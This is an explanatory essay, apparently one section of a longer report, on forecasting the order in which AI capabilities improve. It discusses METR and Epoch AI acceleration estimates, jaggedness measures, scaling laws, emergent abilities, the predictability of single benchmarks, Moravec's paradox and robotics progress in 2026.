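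METR's latest update tried to cover work that depends on judgment. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluates publicly available models on abilities relevant to AI research. The update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially, but models remained weaker at judgment tasks than at coding.

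In one of those tasks, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's researchers graded the designs and considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 reached "borderline above the bar" on test design, up from "clearly below the bar" for models a year earlier.

It is hard to say whether that is slow, because a step between two verbal grades can't be converted into doublings. We therefore can't use it to test Becker's guess that research taste improves at the usual pace. Matt Putz, one of the update's contributors, expects trends on hard-to-check tasks to remain difficult to establish. So AI seems weakest in the domains where its speed of improvement is least certain.

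### Which domains sped up?

A domain's rate of improvement can change over time. In Epoch AI's April 2026 study of acceleration, progress sped up with reasoning models on three of the four measures, but not on the fourth, WeirdML.

The analysts scored each curve mainly by its typical error over the six months after the data used to fit it, and they repeated the test each time they added an observation. They also prepared the data in four ways, partly because a company that releases models more often can seem to progress faster. Their broad conclusions were the same with all four.

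On the three measures that accelerated, reasoning models made a one-time jump and then followed a steeper trend. Several smoothly accelerating curves also forecast well, so the study is better evidence that progress sped up than of how much it sped up.

The study doesn't compare separate domains. The measures that accelerated lean towards programming and mathematics. WeirdML also requires working code but shows a different trend, and unlike those measures it limits attempts and tools. If the different trend is real, progress in one subject can speed up under some working conditions and not under others. The evidence for this is thin, because Epoch AI could score forecasts on WeirdML only from January 2025, after reasoning models had arrived.

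Becker doubts that reasoning training accounts for most of the apparent break in METR's trend. He suggests that the tasks that still separate the best models increasingly resemble the ones developers train on, since both must be easy to check automatically. Measured progress would then be real but would cover a shrinking part of what people want from AI. He also says the break could be luck, since there were only about 20 effective data points at the time, but concedes that this becomes less plausible as more arrive.

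A second speed-up came in late 2025, at least at one company. METR staff spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Scores on Anthropic's own version of the ECI, which includes unreleased models, had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to a passage quoted by The Indian Express. METR judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, but limited this conclusion to well-specified tasks.

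Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models gave 1.4. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' are. METR also cautions, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check, and that growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make any later period look fast. Outsiders can't examine much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

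Even if the figure of 1.9 is exactly right, it doesn't reveal which abilities sped up. Consider an invented index that averages four domains, each of which gains 10 points a year at first. Here are three ways for the average to grow 1.9 times as fast:

| Points gained a year | Before | Everything speeds up | Mathematics and coding speed up | Only coding speeds up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 10 | 19 | 28 | 10 |
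| Coding | 10 | 19 | 28 | 46 |
| Law | 10 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| Medicine | 10 | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| **Average** | **10** | **19** | **19** | **19** |

The bottom row alone isn't enough to tell the last three columns apart. A lawyer who halved every waiting time because the average speed had nearly doubled would be about right in the first of these columns and badly wrong in the other two.

An average can also accelerate when no domain does. Suppose mathematics always gains 25 points a year and law always gains 5. If mathematics has a quarter of the weight, the average gains 10 points a year. If new benchmarks raise that weight to 70%, the average gains 19. The ECI isn't a simple average, and Epoch AI's statistical method is designed to keep its scale consistent as tests change. But the trend can still steepen this way if the newer, harder benchmarks mostly test abilities that are improving quickly,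 which is the possibility Becker raises.

Comparing two aggregates gives a hint about where a gain occurred. In May 2026, METR's time horizon jumped with Anthropic's Claude Mythos, but the AI critic Marcus noted in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that the model was close to trend on the ECI. He took this as a sign that its big advance was in coding. That is plausible because the ECI covers more kinds of work than METR's measure. The jump may also partly reflect noise, since Mythos had reached 16 hours and METR considers its measurements unreliable beyond that point. Scores for each domain before and after a speed-up would be much better evidence than either aggregate.

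### Are AI's abilities becoming more even?

If weak domains improve faster than strong ones, AI's profile should become smoother. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, propose a way to measure this. Morris and her colleagues at Google DeepMind first compare the model with people on each task:

zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ) / sᵢ.

Here xᵢ is the model's score on task i, μᵢ is the human average and sᵢ is the standard deviation of human scores, so a z of 1 means one standard deviation better than the average person in the comparison group. They cap z at a limit such as 3 in either direction, so that a hugely superhuman score can't dominate. The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of the model's capped z-scores over all N tasks:

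J = √( (1/N) Σ (zᵢ − z̄)² ),

where z̄ is their mean. A model that is equally far above or below people on every task has a J of zero.

Their worked example uses two tests, the AIME 2025 mathematics contest and ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles:

| Model | Mathematics (z) | Visual puzzles (z) | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 0.91 |

The newer model is better at both and has a lower J because it improved much more on the puzzles. Morris and colleagues present this as a simplified illustration of the method and leave measuring real models to future research.

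The example can't show that AI's abilities in general are evening out. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, so it falls whenever those scores converge. The maximum scores also made convergence likely here. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.2 out of 15 in mathematics, so a perfect score would have raised its z by only 0.51, compared with 2.59 on the puzzles. A model with perfect scores on both would have a J of 0.47, well below Gemini 2.5 Pro's 1.50, regardless of its other abilities.

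Adding one task on which the models did not improve can reverse the result. Suppose we added a third task on which both models scored the minimum of −3 and kept their other scores as they are. J would then rise from 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The profile would look more jagged because the newer model had improved on two tasks but not the third. Whether AI's abilities seem to be evening out therefore depends on how many slowly improving ones the list of tasks includes. The paper cautions that too few categories can hide important peaks and dips.

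## Can the score on a single test be predicted from overall capability or computing power?

Rates of improvement describe models that already exist. Forecasting which test AI will pass first requires predicting how a future model will score on each one. Many researchers have tried to predict scores from the computing power used in training, because developers decide on that in advance.

### From computing power to a test score

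A language model first learns by predicting the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. For each token, the loss is −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and researchers average this over the whole text. A loss of 0.69 means p is typically about one half, and perfect prediction would give a loss of 0.

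Loss falls so regularly with scale that researchers call the relationship a scaling law. The most widely used form is

loss = ε + A / N^α + B / D^β,

where N is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), D is the number of training tokens, and the rest are constants fitted to data. Training takes computing power roughly proportional to N × D. If a developer raises both in the best proportion, each tenfold increase in computing power removes the same fraction of the loss above ε, which is the part no model could remove.

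This law holds only for well-tuned models. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) trained small models with many combinations of settings, such as how fast the model learns. They could not find a reliable law with 4 or 16 combinations at each model size, but they found an accurate one with 256. Larger models are easier to tune. The share of random combinations that came close to the best loss rose from 8% at 4 million parameters to 28% at 134 million.

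The link from loss to performance on any particular task is much weaker, as Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*. Versions of GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion parameters got under 1% of three-digit additions right, while the 13-billion version got 8% and the 175-billion version 80%. Loss falls smoothly with size, but any one task is a tiny part of what a model learns to predict. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are easier to predict than a single day.

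Suppose one token in 1,000 is the answer to a sum, and the probability a model assigns to those tokens rises from 10% to 95%. The loss on those tokens falls from 2.30 to 0.05, but the average loss over all text falls by only about 0.002. A model could therefore go from very poor to excellent at sums while its average loss barely changes.

### Do abilities appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. The paper lists dozens of examples. GPT-3 began to manage three-digit addition at about 2 × 10²² training operations, and beat guessing on the general knowledge test MMLU at about 3 × 10²³. No model beat guessing on Word in Context, which asks whether a word has the same meaning in two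 sentences, until PaLM, a Google model trained with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

Researchers found these thresholds, and the order of advance they suggest, only afterwards, and the thresholds differ between families of models. LaMDA, another Google model, needed about 10²³ operations to do the arithmetic, roughly four times as many as GPT-3. Failures below a threshold were also easy to misread. When GPT-3 did no better than chance on Word in Context, its developers suggested that its architecture or training objective might be the cause, but PaLM later succeeded with about eight times the computing power and no major change to either.

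Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, replied that most of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. If an answer takes L steps, every step must be right, and each is right with probability p independently of the others, then

chance of a correct answer = p^L.

The table shows what happens as p rises steadily:

| Accuracy per step | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps | 30 steps |
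|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 11% | 0.1% |
| 85% | 85% | 61% | 20% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 35% | 4% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 60% | 21% |

Success on the ten-step task rises from 11% to 60% while accuracy per step rises only from 80% to 95%. Success on the thirty-step task seems to appear suddenly. The model in the top row would probably score zero on a test of 100 thirty-step tasks, although its true success rate is slightly above zero.

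Schaeffer and his coauthors tested this on GPT-3's arithmetic. When they counted wrong digits instead of wrong answers, performance improved smoothly with model size. When they used many more questions, even the small models beat chance. They also found that in BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing scores.

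The formula also implies that AI should master shorter tasks first, provided that steps are equally hard in every task. To succeed half the time, a model must get each step right 79% of the time on three-step tasks, 93% on ten-step tasks and 98% on thirty-step tasks. But a step in a legal argument may be much harder than a step in a sum. The formula also assumes that steps are independent, and Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that they aren't really.

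### What the scoring explanation leaves out

The scoring method doesn't explain every jump. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) rescored MMLU and a Chinese exam benchmark by the probability that models gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually. Performance still began to improve only after loss fell below a certain level.

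A model's score can also depend on chance in training. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained models on addition many times, changing only the random starting point. On problems longer than those in training, the results fell into two clusters even under a continuous score. For abilities like this, forecasters could at most use scale to predict the probability that a given training run will produce them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, concludes that the choice of score explains some but not all reported cases of emergence.

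*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the more practical objection that, for general abilities, people often care about the all-or-nothing result, and researchers may identify the smooth measure only after they have seen the jump. Someone who needs a correct tax return gets little from one with nine correct steps out of ten. Wei and colleagues had already found smooth improvement on six BIG-Bench tasks, where the loss on the correct answers was falling while the scores were still close to chance, but this didn't show at what scale the scores would rise.

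The way a test is scored helps explain many jumps in results, but that doesn't make the jumps easy to forecast. A forecaster would have to choose the right smoothly changing measure beforehand and know how it translates into the score they want to predict.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

Predicting a score from computing power is difficult even for simple tests. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) traced the steps from computing power to score on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks, using five families of models, in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* For each question, they measured how closely the models' results tracked the computing power used to train them.

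Researchers first measured the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions, this probability had a correlation above 0.75 with computing power for about 90% of questions. When they instead calculated the correct option's share of the probability given to the available options, only about 40% of questions had a correlation that high. Marking each answer right or wrong weakened the relationship further.

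Scores on multiple-choice tests are hard to predict because they depend on the probabilities a model gives the wrong options as well as the correct one. Suppose a model gives the correct option a probability of 2% and the closest wrong option 1%, with most of the rest going to words that aren't among the options. A larger model gives them 4% and 5%. The larger model gets the question wrong even though its probability for the correct answer has doubled. To predict the score, a forecaster must also predict how much probability a larger model will give each wrong option, and scaling laws for loss don't cover that. Continuous scores didn't solve the problem, because they also depend on the wrong options.

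### Averages and single tasks

In *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2024), David Owen fitted curves to the results of existing models and used them to predict the scores of models trained with ten times the computing power. For the average score on BIG-Bench Hard, a difficult subset of BIG-Bench, the predictions were off by about 6 percentage points on average. For individual BIG-Bench tasks, they were off by about 18 points, but were still clearly better than chance.

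Averages are easier to predict because overestimates on some tasks cancel underestimates on others. If forecasts for K tasks have typical error s, and the errors on any two tasks have correlation r, then

typical error of the average = s √( r + (1 − r) / K ).

If predictions for 25 tasks were each off by 18 points and the errors were uncorrelated, the predicted average would be off by 3.6 points. A correlation of 0.07 between the errors would raise that to about 5.9. Owen's two figures are therefore roughly what we would expect if nearly all of the error were specific to each task. The comparison is loose because the two figures cover different sets of tasks.

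Averaging scores across tasks can't remove a prediction error that the tasks share. MMLU averages scores over 57 subjects, but Ganguli and colleagues note that every version of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30% on it, when guessing would give 25%. The 280-billion-parameter version scored 60%.

Errors on individual tasks can cancel out in an average score, but they still affect a forecast of which task a model will do better on. Suppose a forecaster expects the next model to score 20 points higher on one task than on another, and both forecasts have Owen's typical error of 18 points. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the model will score higher on the task with the lower forecast about one time in four. If single tasks were as predictable as the average, with errors of 6 points, this would happen only about 3% of the time. An accurate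 forecast of an average score is therefore little help in ranking the tasks within it, unless their expected scores are far apart.

### Predicting one test from the others

Computing power is a poor guide partly because some developers get much more out of it than others. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoid this problem by predicting a model's score on one test from its scores on other tests. Their method has four steps:

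1. They collect the scores of 77 openly available models, from 21 families, on eight standard benchmarks.
2. They reduce each model's scores to three numbers by principal component analysis. The first number is close to general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming. Together they capture about 97% of the variation.
3. They check that these numbers rise in a straight line with the logarithm of computing power within each family. Families differ in how much ability they get from the same computing power.
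4. They fit an S-shaped curve that turns a weighted sum of the three numbers into a score on the target test.

To test the method, Ruan and his coauthors fitted it to 47 weaker models and predicted the scores of 30 stronger ones. They used four BIG-Bench tasks from the list of emergent abilities, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. The predictions were much more accurate than ones based on computing power. Using models that scored barely above chance, the method could often predict where scores would start to rise sharply. The researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024, and the curves remained accurate for 20 models released over the next few months, such as Llama 3.1 405B.

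The same approach used the results of weaker models to predict how well GPT-4 would do as an agent. Programming ability had a large weight in those predictions. This test is less convincing than the others because the researchers held out only one or two models on each agent benchmark.

The method uses three numbers rather than one, so it can predict different orders for different models. If two models have the same general ability, the one that is better at programming should succeed at agent tasks first. A single index would give both models the same expected score.

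This method has two limits as a forecast of which capabilities will advance earliest. First, it needs the future model's scores on the standard benchmarks, so it can predict how a model that is good at eight tests will do on a ninth, but not when such a model will exist. A forecaster who wants dates must first predict all three numbers. Second, it needs some models to have begun succeeding at the target task, and no model has done so yet for the most distant tasks.

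### How often do trends for single tasks hold?

Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, are much more pessimistic. Of the 46 tasks they re-examined from an earlier study by Gadre and colleagues, only 18 (39%) had scores that followed a simple, predictable trend as loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, rose and then fell, jumped around, showed no trend, or rose suddenly. Gadre and colleagues had found clear trends in the same data by averaging across tasks, so here too the average was predictable even though many individual tasks were not.

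The 39% figure somewhat understates how predictable single tasks are. It counts only tasks that follow a straight line after a standard transformation of the loss. Tasks whose scores rose sharply count as failures, although an S-shaped curve, the kind Owen and Ruan both fitted, describes them better. An S-curve is still hard to extend from its flat early part, so using one may help more with describing past results than with forecasting.

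Small changes in method can also change the trend. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday reasoning, scores rose and fell in Gadre's data but improved steadily in another group's, which used a different number of answer choices. The text used to measure loss also matters. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings, models trained on two collections of web text followed the same trend when the researchers measured loss on ordinary web pages. When they measured it on computer code, one collection seemed much better than the other.

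Lourie and colleagues are more optimistic in their 2026 follow-up study, but only when the training data stay the same. They rely on earlier evidence that models trained on the same data have the same abilities at the same loss, even if they differ in size or architecture. This helps researchers compare designs, but it is less useful for forecasting frontier models, because developers keep changing their data. It also doesn't show in advance which abilities will appear at which loss.

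### What do Epoch AI's curves predict?

Forecasters can now predict a frontier model's score on a single benchmark without knowing its loss or computing power. Epoch AI publishes the fitted curve for each benchmark in the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), so a forecast that the frontier will reach an ECI score of 168.6 can be converted into an expected score on each benchmark. The curves also give the order in which models should reach a given score on the different benchmarks.

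How well the curves fit is weak evidence that this order is right, because the same results determine both each model's ECI and the shape of the curves. A fair test would be to fit the curves to old data only and compare their predictions with later scores.

There is also reason to expect patterns in the errors. A model that is unusually good at mathematics for its ECI will tend to beat its expected score on many mathematics tests at once. The effect is larger on tests with steeper curves. If a test's difficulty equals the model's ECI, five extra points of mathematical ability raise the expected score from 50% to 62% on a shallow curve (a = 0.1) and to 92% on a steep one (a = 0.5). Errors can also depend on the developer. The "Claudiness" component suggests that Anthropic's 2025 models would score above their curves on agent tasks and below them on vision tasks. If developers of open models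 tune them more heavily to popular benchmarks, and Epoch AI sees some evidence that they do, the curves will overestimate those models' scores on tests the developers ignored.

Changes in training can cause larger errors. Suppose models' ability on a test rose at the same rate as the index, 6 points a year, and kept rising at that rate after the index sped up to 14 points a year, as Epoch AI's WeirdML results suggest can happen. A year after the change, a curve fitted before it would overestimate models' ability on that test by 8 points.

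### What does a faster fall in loss say about particular abilities?

In November 2026, OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* gave an unusually direct look at loss and abilities at the frontier. Its author, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of the company's models after their first stage of training, measured on OpenAI's own code, and described what became possible at each level:

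| Loss | Model | Abilities at that level |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 | GPT-3.5 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 | GPT-4 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| About 0.76 | A later model | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Future models | Unknown |

Pachocki expects further transformative abilities in the last row of the table but doesn't know which ones, and says nobody could have known beforehand that the earlier ones would appear at those levels. The table lists the order in which abilities appeared and was written afterward. It is also selective, because it includes striking successes and leaves out whatever the models still did badly.

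METR calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as it did from 2022 through 2025, although standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown. If each ability appeared at a fixed and known loss threshold, a faster fall would make all of them arrive sooner without changing their order. Since no one knows the thresholds, we can expect surprises sooner, but the faster fall is little help in predicting whether the next one will be in chemistry or in law.

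Much of the improvement in models also doesn't show up in loss. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. Over the same period, the ECI of OpenAI's models rose from 126 to 155. Most of that gain must have come from reasoning and other later training, which loss doesn't capture. Someone forecasting from loss alone would have expected almost no new abilities in those years.

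Mowshowitz mentions possible problems with the record. OpenAI changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may affect comparisons between earlier and later models. Toby Ord, a philosopher, worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but doesn't rule out.

Using code as the test text is a bigger problem for questions about which abilities advance first. A company that adds more and better code to its training data could lower this loss without making its models better at medicine. Lourie's HellaSwag result is a small example of how loss on code can mislead about an unrelated ability. OpenAI itself notes that predicting code is a poor measure of the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what they were trained on.

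Equal drops in loss may not be equally important either, because nobody knows the floor, ε. A fall from 0.80 to 0.76 removes 8% of the avoidable loss (the part above the floor) if the floor is 0.30, and 27% if it is 0.65. Pachocki expects small reductions in loss near the floor to bring larger improvements in ability, so even a precise forecast of loss would leave the size of the next improvement uncertain.

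Microsoft has made a more direct test possible. It measured its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokens and reported a loss of 0.819. Mowshowitz quotes Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, as saying this is close to the loss of the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Researchers could give both base models the same later training and compare them field by field. If their strengths differed, loss alone would not be enough to predict which abilities a model has, even after it has been trained.

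## Does difficulty for humans show what AI will master first?

Forecasters can measure how hard a task is for people before any AI model succeeds at it, which loss and test scores don't allow. Two popular ways to use human difficulty as a guide to AI seem to contradict each other. According to Moravec's paradox, what is easy for people is hard for AI, so AI will master it last. METR's time horizon is based on the assumption that AI succeeds first at the tasks people finish fastest. Both can be right if the paradox applies across different kinds of skill, such as walking and algebra, and the time horizon applies to tasks of the same kind.

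### Moravec's argument

In *Mind Children* (1988), the robotics researcher Hans Moravec observed that computers could fairly easily match adults on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that engineers could hardly give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Moravec's *The Universal Robot* (1991) describes how this first became clear in the early 1970s, when researchers at MIT and Stanford connected computers to television cameras and robot arms. Programs that only reasoned did about as well as college freshmen, but the best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks.

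His argument has four steps:

1. Perception and movement are old. Survival has depended on them for hundreds of millions of years, so evolution has organised large parts of the brain for them. Abstract reasoning may be less than 100,000 years old, and people aren't very good at it.
2. Effort is therefore a misleading guide to difficulty. Seeing and walking feel easy because everyone has excellent machinery for them.
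3. Reproducing that machinery takes far more computation than reproducing human reasoning.
4. Computing power grows fairly steadily, so machines should match people at reasoning first and at perception and movement last.

The third step rests on an estimate that Moravec made from the human eye. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching a retina takes

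1,000,000 × 100 × 10 = 1 billion instructions per second.

Moravec's *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) scales up from the retina to the whole brain, which is about 100,000 times as large, and arrives at 100 trillion instructions per second. His 1991 estimate was ten times lower. In 1991, he also judged the average computer to be a million times better than a person at arithmetic, about equal in narrow areas such as chess, and a million times worse at perception and movement.

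In his 1998 paper, Moravec compares human skills to a landscape and computing power to a rising flood. Arithmetic and rote memorisation are lowlands that were already under water. Theorem proving and chess are foothills, which the water had just reached. Locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction are the peaks, which he expected the flood to cover within another half-century.

Moravec's flood metaphor has the same form as the single-ability model behind the ECI. The water level is AI's ability, the height of the land is a task's difficulty, and a faster flood changes the dates but not the order. Moravec, however, got the heights from evolution instead of from test scores. But the retina estimate gives only a total for the brain, with no separate figures for walking, cooking or conversation, so it can't rank those tasks by difficulty.

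*Moravec's paradox and its implications* (Erdil, 2024) gives a more recent example. Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, which people struggle to do in their heads, but until the 2010s they couldn't match people at the easy task of drawing a box around every cat in a photograph. Erdil also suggests estimating how much evolution has refined a skill by looking at how much people differ in it. Nearly everyone can walk well, but mathematical ability varies enormously, which suggests that evolution has refined it less and that AI should master it earlier. This measure makes the theory easier to test, although people also differ because of practice, since everyone practises walking but few people practise algebra.

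### The problem of chosen examples

In January 2026, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argued in AI as Normal Technology's *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A test would take a sample of tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and check whether the two ratings run in opposite directions. People who cite the paradox instead use examples that AI researchers find interesting, which come from only two of the four cells in this table:

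| | Easy for AI | Hard for AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Tic-tac-toe, measuring an image's brightness | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, reading undeciphered scripts |

Suppose there are 100 tasks, with 25 in each of four groups: easy for both people and AI, hard for both, easy only for people, and easy only for AI. Across all 100, difficulty for people doesn't predict difficulty for AI. But programmers solve tasks that are easy for both, like tic-tac-toe, every day without remarking on it, and serious researchers mostly avoid problems on which nobody makes progress. If we leave out the tasks that are easy for both or hard for both, every remaining task that is hard for people is easy for AI, and Moravec's paradox seems to hold perfectly.

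A forum post, *Moravec's paradox comes from the availability heuristic*, makes much the same argument and concludes that the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated rather than opposite. One reply adds that the range between easy and very difficult for people is narrow compared with the range of possible problems. In symbolic manipulation, for instance, a person might manage three items easily and find thirty very hard. At any given date, most kinds of problem are therefore either trivial or impossible for computers across the whole range of human difficulty. Within one kind, though, problems that are harder for people may also be harder for computers, which METR's method depends on.

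This objection refutes the popular slogan more clearly than it refutes Moravec. His landscape contains only things that people can do, so predicting stock prices doesn't belong on it. His forecast also requires only that perception and movement come after reasoning, not that human and machine difficulty be opposites in general.

Narayanan also doubts the evolutionary explanation. The reasoning programs that impressed Moravec worked in closed domains with complete rules, such as chess or stacking blocks, and failed in open-ended ones. Open-ended reasoning needs common sense, which AI researchers have found hard to reproduce even though it comes easily to people. Abstract reasoning may depend on what animal brains learned over hundreds of millions of years, rather than being a separate skill.

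Moravec had noticed part of this problem. In 1991, he wrote that a medical program might prescribe an antibiotic for a broken bicycle, and he listed common sense among the things computers did a million times worse than people. His theory therefore fits late progress in law as well as in plumbing. But this makes it less useful for forecasting, because someone has to decide how much common sense a task requires before placing it on the landscape.

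Computer vision is a better counterexample. People cited it as a standard example of a task that is easy for humans and hard for machines until object recognition improved sharply around 2012. That was years before any model did well on the mathematics and coding tests described earlier, so AI made progress on an evolutionarily ancient skill before several recent ones. The breakthrough fits Moravec's claim about computation. According to Narayanan, researchers had most of the scientific ideas by the 1980s but needed graphics chips to make them work. Computing power may help explain when a skill becomes possible for AI, even if the skill's evolutionary age doesn't predict whether AI will master it before other skills.

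### Mathematics, clocks and puzzles

AI has progressed in mathematics roughly as Moravec expected. In 1996, the program EQP proved a conjecture in algebra that mathematicians had failed to prove for sixty years, and AI has since proved much more famous theorems. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath.

AI models also struggle with some tasks that people find easy. Stanford University's annual AI Index for 2026, as reported by R&D World, found that the best model on a test of reading analog clocks was right 50.1% of the time, compared with 90.1% for people. Yet a version of Google's Gemini had reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, with 35 points out of 42. In February 2026, a company asked 53 models whether to walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away, and 42 said to walk, overlooking that the car has to get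 there too.

The clock result shows that a task can be easy for people and hard for AI, but it doesn't support Moravec's evolutionary explanation. Reading clocks is a recent skill that children learn at school, like arithmetic, so his theory would predict that AI masters it early.

The index also includes tasks that take people years of training and are hard for AI too, a category that believers in the paradox tend to ignore. The best systems scored below 20% on a benchmark that involves replicating astrophysics papers. On PaperArena, a test of research skills, the best system scored 38.8%, while experts with doctorates scored 83.5%.

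A newer result goes against the paradox. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, all of which people can solve. Its designers use it to measure the remaining gap between people and AI. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and OpenAI gives its overall score as 99.9%. The software around the model contributed a lot to that score, which was 62.7% with the standard setup, according to the software company MindStudio. Even so, the same model nearly reached the maximum both on games that people can pick up unaided and on mathematics that hardly anyone can do. Neither the paradox nor its opposite would have helped much to predict which of those tests AI would master first.

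### How far has robotics come?

Robotics is the main test of the paradox because it combines perception with movement. Rivière and Denain (2026), in *Where Autonomy Works*, assessed what autonomous robots could do in February 2026, judging each task by the best robot of any shape. They excluded machines that follow a fixed script or that a person steers remotely. For industrial tasks, they found:

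| Task | Stage reached |
|---|---|
| Picking warehouse items of varying weight and fragility | In commercial use, over 99% reliable |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | Works in the lab, about four times slower than a worker |
| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Serious limits even in the lab |
| Inserting keys and other small objects | Serious limits even in the lab |
| Assembling IKEA furniture | Early research |

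Robots that mainly move around were further ahead, and already delivered food in several cities, carried goods through warehouses and inspected remote infrastructure. Among household tasks, folding laundry and tidying were closest to practical use. Cooking had the widest gap between demonstrations and the full task, since no robot had attempted a complete recipe such as a pasta dish or a salad.

This order does not fit well with a theory based on evolutionary age. Animals moved around for hundreds of millions of years before any of them had hands that could turn a key, so under the theory, navigation should have come after fine handwork. However, robots have an easier navigation problem than animals did, because engineers can give them wheels and maps.

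Rivière and Denain consider transfer, which means handling new objects and places without extensive retraining, a bigger obstacle for robots than speed. Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day, or tidy a home while its owner is out. Warehouse picking requires less transfer because companies can keep the surroundings stable and design them around the robot. The difficulty of a physical task for AI therefore depends heavily on where it happens, so it can't be judged only by how long ago the skill evolved or how much effort the task takes a person.

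Robots improved quickly over the rest of 2026. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2, its first model to control a humanoid's whole body instead of only the upper half. A robot running it could walk to a table, pick up a watering can and put it in a bin. Success depended greatly on the type of hand. According to Humanoid Guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, the robot with five-fingered hands unscrewed a light bulb 92% of the time, but succeeded only 36% of the time at screwing one in, 44% at tying a trash bag and 32% at a task with a dustpan. A robot with simple grippers succeeded 74% to 90% of the time, though on different tasks.

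Its successor, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed in November. Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (2026) describes a pilot on working production lines in Hungary and Germany. A humanoid took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and arranged them on trays in the order each car needed, succeeding 96% of the time. In more than 200 laboratory tasks, including tying a bow on a gift box and moving liquid with a pipette, Google DeepMind reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than with earlier versions, depending on the task. The factory result is impressive, but the job is narrow and the surroundings are stable, as in warehouse picking, so it doesn't show that robots will soon work in homes.

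General-purpose language models can also operate robots to some extent. In July, Anthropic found that they mostly failed when they had to control the joints directly, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a controller already trained to move the robot. Artificial Analysis (2026) later had models operate a simulated humanoid on ten household and industrial tasks after some practice. This benchmark is still a research preview, and success in a simulation doesn't guarantee success with a real robot.

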